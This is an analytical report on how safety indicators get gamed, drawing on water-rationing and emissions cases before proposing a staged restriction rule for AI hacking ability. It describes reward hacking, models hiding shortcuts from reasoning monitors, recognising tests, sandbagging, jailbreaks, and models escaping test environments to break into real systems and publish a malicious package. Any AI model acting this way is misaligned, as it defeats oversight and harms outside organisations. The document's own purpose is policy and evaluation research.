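Many rules compare a reading with an earlier one, so people can also benefit from changing the earlier one. For example, the water emergency policy that Corpus Christi approved in June 2026 allows apartment buildings, businesses, large-volume users and wholesale customers 25 percent less water than they used in the past. Only households get an allowance that doesn't depend on past use.

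For each calendar month, the city sets an apartment building's baseline by dropping the lowest of its three readings from 2023 through 2025 and averaging the other two. Saving water in only one of those years therefore doesn't lower a building's baseline, but saving for longer does. If a building used 100,000 gallons a month in 2023 and 80,000 in 2024 and 2025, its baseline would be 90,000 gallons, while a building that used 100,000 throughout would have a baseline of 100,000.

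| | Building that saved | Building that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, gallons a month | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowance in an emergency | 67,500 | 75,000 |
| Monthly surcharge if it uses 80,000 | $50 | $20 |

The building that saved water would pay more than twice as much for the same use. It has probably also made the easiest savings already, such as fixing leaks.

Nobody could game these baselines after June, because the years they cover were over. The city also needed to account for a hospital using more water than a bakery. But customers can learn from the policy that saving water before the next drought could reduce their allowance during it. A fixed allowance per apartment, or per unit of business output, would avoid this, though the city would need much more information to set it.

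AI rules have baselines too. If a developer compares each year's progress with the year before, a lasting doubling of speed produces a ratio of 2 in the first year and 1 in every later year, even though progress never slows down. METR used a fixed period, March 2024 to October 2025, but the baseline still had a large effect on its estimate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make its later progress look faster.

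Comparisons with rival models can move the baseline without anyone intending it. Google DeepMind may consider what similar public models can already do. If every developer released a model 10 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, each could say it had added little risk. After ten such releases, the danger would be 2.6 times as high.

### Weak tests

A test can also be run in a way that understates the risk. In Flint, Michigan, officials told residents to run their taps for several minutes before the overnight wait that precedes a lead test. Flushing the pipes can wash out lead that people would normally drink, so the samples looked cleaner than the water was. The US Environmental Protection Agency advised against the practice in 2016, after the city's water crisis had become a national scandal.

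To measure what an AI model can do, testers have to draw out its abilities, which they call elicitation. A developer that wants a low score can get one by stopping early. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. It would solve 10 percent of such tasks with one attempt at each, and about 88 percent with 20. Both results would be accurate, but the second would be much closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

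Testers can remedy this by reporting their effort along with the score: how many attempts the model had, which tools and how much computing power it used, and whether they trained it on similar tasks. If the score was still rising when they stopped, officials should treat it as a minimum. A rule could also specify the least effort that counts as a test, but that amount would have to rise as attackers' methods improved.

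Surveys can also be weak tests. METR thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report showed very little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could influence the answers. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based only on the evidence presented there, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, supported the conclusion. A low estimate of danger can be right even when the argument for it is poor, but if poor arguments are enough to satisfy a trigger, a wrong estimate will eventually satisfy it too.

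### Training on the indicator

A developer can train a model until it scores well on a test. This is fine if the training also makes the model safer, but it may change only what the test detects. Similarly, pumping water into the ground beside the J-17 well, whose water level helps set the Edwards Aquifer's drought stages, would raise the reading there but do little for the rest of the aquifer.

Google measured an effect of this kind. Models sometimes earn a high score in training through reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut such as rewriting the check a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of a shortcut. In one small training run, separate from any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*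 (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety report.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A safety team that tracked only the terms would have seen a large improvement, even though signs of shortcuts in the solutions were increasing. If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

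Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. It was still one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

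Developers should keep at least one good indicator out of training. A model's written reasoning is especially worth protecting, because monitors given that reasoning generally catch far more shortcuts than monitors given only the model's actions.

The result is also a reason to ask how testers measured any improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That finding is much more reassuring if the testers counted what the models did than if they counted what the models wrote about it.

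### When the model recognizes the test

Measuring dry grass or a reservoir doesn't change how the grass burns or how much water the reservoir holds, but Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. The software detected laboratory test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them in normal traffic.

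AI models can also recognize tests, without being programmed to do so. Clues may include an artificial company name, an unusually convenient temptation or a question the model has seen before. In experiments, a model's beliefs about oversight and about its grader's ability can affect whether it takes a shortcut. A model might therefore behave better in a test than in use, or do worse on purpose when a high score would bring restrictions.

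Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 10 percent of the rest. Testers would measure a rate of 2 percent. If they knew which tests the model had recognized, they could leave those out and measure the true rate, 10 percent. But if the model mentions its suspicion in only 50 percent of all tests, leaving those out would give 4 percent, less than half the true rate.

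Evaluators have several ways to correct for this:

- They make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work.
- They look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. Sometimes they can suppress the internal signal that it is in a test and check whether its behavior gets worse.
- They compare test results with a sample of what the model does in ordinary use, much as researchers did with Volkswagen's cars.
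- To detect deliberate failure, they train the model on the task or add small random changes to its weights. Random changes usually make a model worse, so a higher score suggests it was holding back.

None of these is a complete solution. More realistic tests are expensive, and more capable models may learn to recognize them too. Training draws out hidden ability only if the model sometimes tries the successful approach, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Researchers have built models that avoid trying it, and some current models can reason about doing so when they know enough about their training. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance. Every assessment that triggers or lifts a restriction should include such a section, with an estimate of how far the score could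 be off.

### Which countermeasures work

Using several indicators helps only if the same method can't distort all of them. Rafael owned both the boats and the dealer, so he could falsify both sets of records. Five tests written by the same company have a similar weakness, and a model that can recognize tests could distort all five results. A better combination would include a capability test, a sample of real use and reports from outside victims or security firms, because a developer or a model would have to distort each in a different way.

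Unpublished tests are a good defense against training on the indicator. If a model scores 90 percent on the public questions and 70 percent on equally hard unpublished ones, it has probably learned the public test. But outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't see, and if the test runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions. Evaluators could publish each set of questions after using it and write a new one. New questions don't fix weak elicitation, though, and they don't help if a model recognizes new tests as easily as old ones.

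Random audits work best against widespread cheating. If a developer submits 50 test results, 5 of them false, and an auditor repeats 10 chosen at random, the auditor has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one false result. If only one is false, the chance is 20 percent. An auditor should therefore always repeat the few results that determine the restriction stage and choose at random among the rest.

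A penalty's deterrent effect depends on how likely the developer is to get caught. If cheating is worth $10 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the penalty has to be above $100 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. California's law on advanced AI caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is far too low to deter a company that could earn much more by releasing a model a month sooner. The European limit of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is more serious. A large penalty can also backfire if it applies to honest mistakes, because staff may then avoid running tests that could produce bad news. The penalty should be much heavier for concealing a result than for reporting a dangerous one.

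Outside evaluators can help with nearly every kind of gaming, but only if they are independent and can see enough. For some plants in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors falsely reported far fewer plants as meeting the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. This is unusually direct evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator.

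### METR at Anthropic

AI companies still choose their own evaluators, but they have begun to give them much more access. For reviews earlier in 2026, METR worked partly from a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic now gives METR's team company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish their conclusions.

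METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

METR saw more evidence than it could publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that Anthropic thought could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

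Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. That is much better than trusting Anthropic's, and METR did tell the public in its reviews that the models might already have passed the early warning threshold. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for a joint exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

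### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects many of the agreements' terms, and two of the assessors have published their own.

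| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
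| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information or delay publication, but it can't ask Apollo Research to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential to the agreement.

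Transluce's terms are tighter in one important respect. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about such models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. A board committee that oversees safety will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce calls the arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access.

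The limit on internal models is a serious gap, because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could find a similar danger and be unable to tell the public until OpenAI released the model, if it ever did.

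Critics also object to the limits on assessors talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak with employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

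Both companies' arrangements are weaker than the Gujarat system because the company being checked picks the evaluator and decides how much the evaluator sees. An evaluator that refuses payment is under less pressure, but it still has a reason to be agreeable if it wants to be invited back. A regulator could assign evaluators at random from an approved list and pay them from a fee on all developers. It could also narrow the dispute over secrecy by requiring evaluators to publish only whether each indicator had crossed its trigger, how confident they were and whether the company had withheld anything they needed. These findings would not reveal how to train a better model.

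## A worked example: a staged rule for AI hacking ability

Hacking is the easiest AI danger to use for trying out a complete restriction rule, because testers measured it repeatedly during 2026 and companies had to act on the results. The draft rule below is an illustration with invented thresholds, and no regulator or company has adopted it. It treats each model separately and covers only models that, with their safeguards off, get at least halfway through an attack on a small, weakly defended test network.

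### The draft rule

The rule has one indicator each for capability, safeguards and incidents. To measure capability, an outside tester switches off a model's safeguards, has it attack a simulated company network, and calculates the share of runs in which it completes the attack. The tester uses three networks: a small, weakly defended one, a hardened one with no deliberately planted way in, and a hardened one with a live security team. To measure safeguards, the tester switches them back on, tries to get around them, and calculates the share of forbidden hacking requests the model still helps with. The incident indicator is the number of outside organizations whose real systems the model has entered without permission. Each break-in counts for 90 days from the day investigators confirm it.

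Any one indicator is enough to move a model to a stricter stage.

| Stage | Who may use the model | Capability trigger | Safeguard trigger | Incident trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, with filters | none | none | none |
| 2 | Vetted users only | Completes the small network in 10% of runs | Helps with 5% of forbidden requests | not used |
| 3 | The developer's staff only | Completes the hardened network in 10% of runs | not used | 1 organization |
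| 4 | Nobody, except to investigate or repair it in isolation | Completes the hardened network against live defenders in 10% of runs | not used | 2 organizations |

A new model starts in Stage 3 and stays there until an outside tester has run it on every available network. In Stage 1, people use the model through the developer's servers. Publishing the weights would need a separate decision, because nobody could tighten the restriction afterward.

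To move a model down one stage, all three indicators have to recover.

| Stage | Exit rule | Who decides | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to lift | Developer may choose a stricter stage at any time | Not needed |
| 2 | Below 5% on the small network, below 2% of forbidden requests, no break-in still counting | Regulator, using the outside tester's results | Regulator may waive the stage for 60 days, with published reasons |
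| 3 | Below 5% on the hardened network, with the same safeguard and incident conditions | Regulator, as above | Regulator may admit vetted defenders for 30 days, with published reasons |
| 4 | Below 5% against live defenders, with the same safeguard and incident conditions, and a repair that the tester has confirmed | Regulator, as above | None |

A stricter stage begins as soon as the tester reports the result. When a waiver expires, the waived stage applies again unless the model has met the exit rule.

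A trained model doesn't lose abilities, so if the test networks never changed, no model could ever leave Stage 2. The tester therefore rebuilds the networks every three months, adding the security updates and defenses that most companies have installed by then. If defenders are catching up, the same model will complete fewer attacks.

The exit test consists of 100 runs. A model whose true success rate was still 10 percent would have about a 2 percent chance of scoring below 5 percent. In December, the median cost of a successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened network was about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000, a small sum for the developer of such a model.

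### The stages in 2026

The table applies the rule to the main events of 2026. "Warning" is the time from the first evidence that would have tightened the stage to the release or break-in that evidence concerned.

| Date | Model | Stage under the rule | What the company did | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 until tested, then 2 | Gave access to selected organizations | None |
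| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 2 | Released it to the public | None known |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | Released it to the public with filters | About two months, from the Mythos Preview result |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | 3 | Stopped its hacking tests | None; up to three months late |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | Released it, with advanced hacking for vetted users | None from network tests |
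| December 1 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | Had already released both | None; two weeks late for GPT-6.2 |

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

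The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the result is enough for Stage 2, which roughly matches the limits Anthropic had already set by giving access only to selected organizations. The rule would have given no extra warning, and under it those organizations would have had to wait for AISI's result before they could start repairing software.

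A trigger based on steps completed might have tripped earlier. Opus 4.6, released in February, could already get halfway through the attack, so a test then could have alerted developers that a later model might soon finish it.

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. That 100 percent failure rate exceeds the rule's 5 percent trigger. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Both indicators would have kept GPT-5.5 in Stage 2 under the rule, but OpenAI offered it to the public. The absence of a hacking catastrophe after one launch is weak evidence that the restriction would have been a mistake.

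### Epoch AI's review and the release of Fable 5

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It distinguishes finding a software flaw from writing an exploit to make use of it. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview around November.

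The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded across 21 organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. A trigger based on the number of flaws found would therefore have measured spending as well as ability. AISI's network test is better in this respect because it gives every run a fixed budget.

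Epoch's review supports keeping Mythos Preview in Stage 2 but gives no reason to move it to Stage 3. The rule's outcome differs most from Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 on June 9. The underlying model, Mythos 5, was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 would almost certainly have completed the small network with its safeguards off. Even perfect filters could not have moved it to Stage 1, because the rule also requires the capability indicator to recover. The public would have had to wait for Fable 5 until defenders improved or the regulator granted a waiver.

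Under the cost-loss rule, that wait is worthwhile only if the filters leave a lot of risk. A milder version of the draft could let a model into Stage 1 once its safeguards had passed, whatever its capability score. The restriction would also have lost value as open-weight models caught up. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that this had already happened.

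### Break-ins during tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Under the rule, those models would have moved to Stage 3. The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations.

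Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the models did have access. They ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for public releases.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

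In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January and the first search had missed. Anthropic then ran an automated search of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

An incident trigger can take effect months after the incident. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on July 24, but the earliest had occurred in April. It didn't find the January break-in until August. If it had noticed the break-in immediately, the rule would have put Opus 4.6 in Stage 3 before its release in February. The 90 days also run from confirmation because of this delay. If they ran from the break-in, they would have ended by early May, before anyone knew about it.

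Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped. With six break-ins in 141,006 runs, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Developers would need to monitor every run automatically.

The case also exposes a mistake in the draft rule. Stage 3 would have taken Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 away from the public but let the developer continue the kind of internal testing in which the break-ins happened. Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth, so the public version was better protected than the one in the tests. Anthropic responded more usefully by stopping all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found signs of internet access. The draft should therefore require the developer to immediately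 stop the type of work in which a suspected break-in happened, until an outside tester confirms that the environment is sealed.

The stage could also depend on how officials count incidents. Anthropic's total of three organizations includes one for Mythos 5, which would put Mythos 5 in Stage 3. If every organization whose system ran the malicious package counted, it would probably be in Stage 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which AISI reported on August 4. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it access. The draft counts only entry into someone's systems, so other harmful actions would not change the stage.

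Ninety days without a break-in is also a weak exit condition, especially if the developer has stopped running the tests that led to one. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and misread evidence that the systems were real. When researchers recreated a test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An exit rule should include a test like this one, although a model may behave differently with real targets.

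### Astra and the hardened network

By May, AISI's existing networks could no longer distinguish well between the best models. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. Experts reviewed its security design, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

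Several conditions limit how far the result applies to real attacks. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses for public releases. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. However, Thesis9 notes that AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities.

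Under the rule, both Astra models would have moved to Stage 3 on December 1. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September and published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Before December, the rule would have put GPT-6 Astra in Stage 2, because the model would almost certainly have completed the small network. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, it also failed to refuse 8.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, more than the 5 percent trigger. Other filters may have stopped some of these requests, so the rate for the whole system was probably lower.

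AISI tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may have known the result before the public could use the model. If so, a binding rule could have stopped the release, but only if the rule applied to results AISI had not yet published. By December, the result was mainly useful as a warning to defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience.

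A different test would have kept GPT-6 Astra in Stage 2. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could attack a range of real-world systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The two findings may be compatible, because testers have no common definition of "hardened" and AISI's setup error made the attack easier. A regulator would have to specify the exact network, including what access the model has at the start.

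In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but scored about the same on tasks that involved evading detection (52 percent against Sol's 51 percent). A security team might therefore have caught some of the attacks that succeeded in Zero Energy. Stage 4 would need a test against live defenders, but AISI has published no results from one.

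Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 could not have left Stage 3 by December, even after 90 days without a break-in, because AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. If only one tester has a suitable network, a safe model can stay restricted just because it has not been tested yet.

### Moving one trigger

Suppose the Stage 2 capability trigger were 50 percent of runs on the small network instead of 10 percent. The Decoder reported in May that the version of Mythos Preview used by Anthropic's partners completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as the version AISI tested first.

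| Model | Runs completed | Stage with a 10% trigger | Stage with a 50% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 2 | 1, if its safeguards passed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 2 | 2, because its safeguards failed |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 | 2 | 2 |

With the higher trigger, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April if its filters were good enough, and would then have had to withdraw it in May. Anthropic thought at the time that no existing safeguards were good enough, so the safeguard indicator might have kept the model in Stage 2 anyway. GPT-5.5 could have moved to Stage 1 as soon as AISI verified its repaired safeguards. Fable 5 would probably still have been in Stage 2, because it was at least as good at hacking as the partners' version.

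Ten runs are too few to apply either trigger reliably. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten, and one that succeeds half the time has a 38 percent chance of completing fewer than five. The entry test should therefore include more runs, at least for models that score near a trigger.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed Zero Energy in none of its runs and the Astra models completed it in all of theirs, so a Stage 3 trigger of 10, 50 or 90 percent would have produced the same stages. The result is clear but provides no gradual warning. AISI could get more warning by also reporting how far each failed run got, as it did for The Last Ones.

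### Hindsight, saturation and delay

Anyone who writes such a rule in December 2026 already knows which models it should restrict. Someone writing in January might have chosen AISI's expert-level hacking tasks instead. On those, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, Mythos Preview 68.6, GPT-5.4 52.4 and Opus 4.7 48.6. A trigger at 70 percent would have restricted only GPT-5.5, while one at 50 percent would have restricted GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4. A fairer test would fix the thresholds now and apply them to the models of 2027.

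A test also becomes less useful once every leading model does well on it. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons missed the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview because both scored close to the maximum. Zero Energy reached that point on its first use, at least for OpenAI's models. It can still show that a model belongs in Stage 3, but not whether the next model is more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Astra.

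Models keep improving while testers build a replacement network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. At the February rate, models can complete tasks about twice as long by the end of a five-month project like Zero Energy. Testers would have to design each network for the models they expect when it is finished, and start on the next one before a model has beaten the current one.

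Companies also keep improving models during testing. AISI's first published result for Mythos Preview understated the hacking ability already available to Anthropic's partners, who were using the stronger version from April 7. The rule should require developers to submit the exact version they plan to release, and to submit it again after any training that could improve its hacking.

More testing has its own danger, because testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in tests of this kind. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet throughout. Every tester should have to do the same, and have someone else check that there is no connection before the first run.
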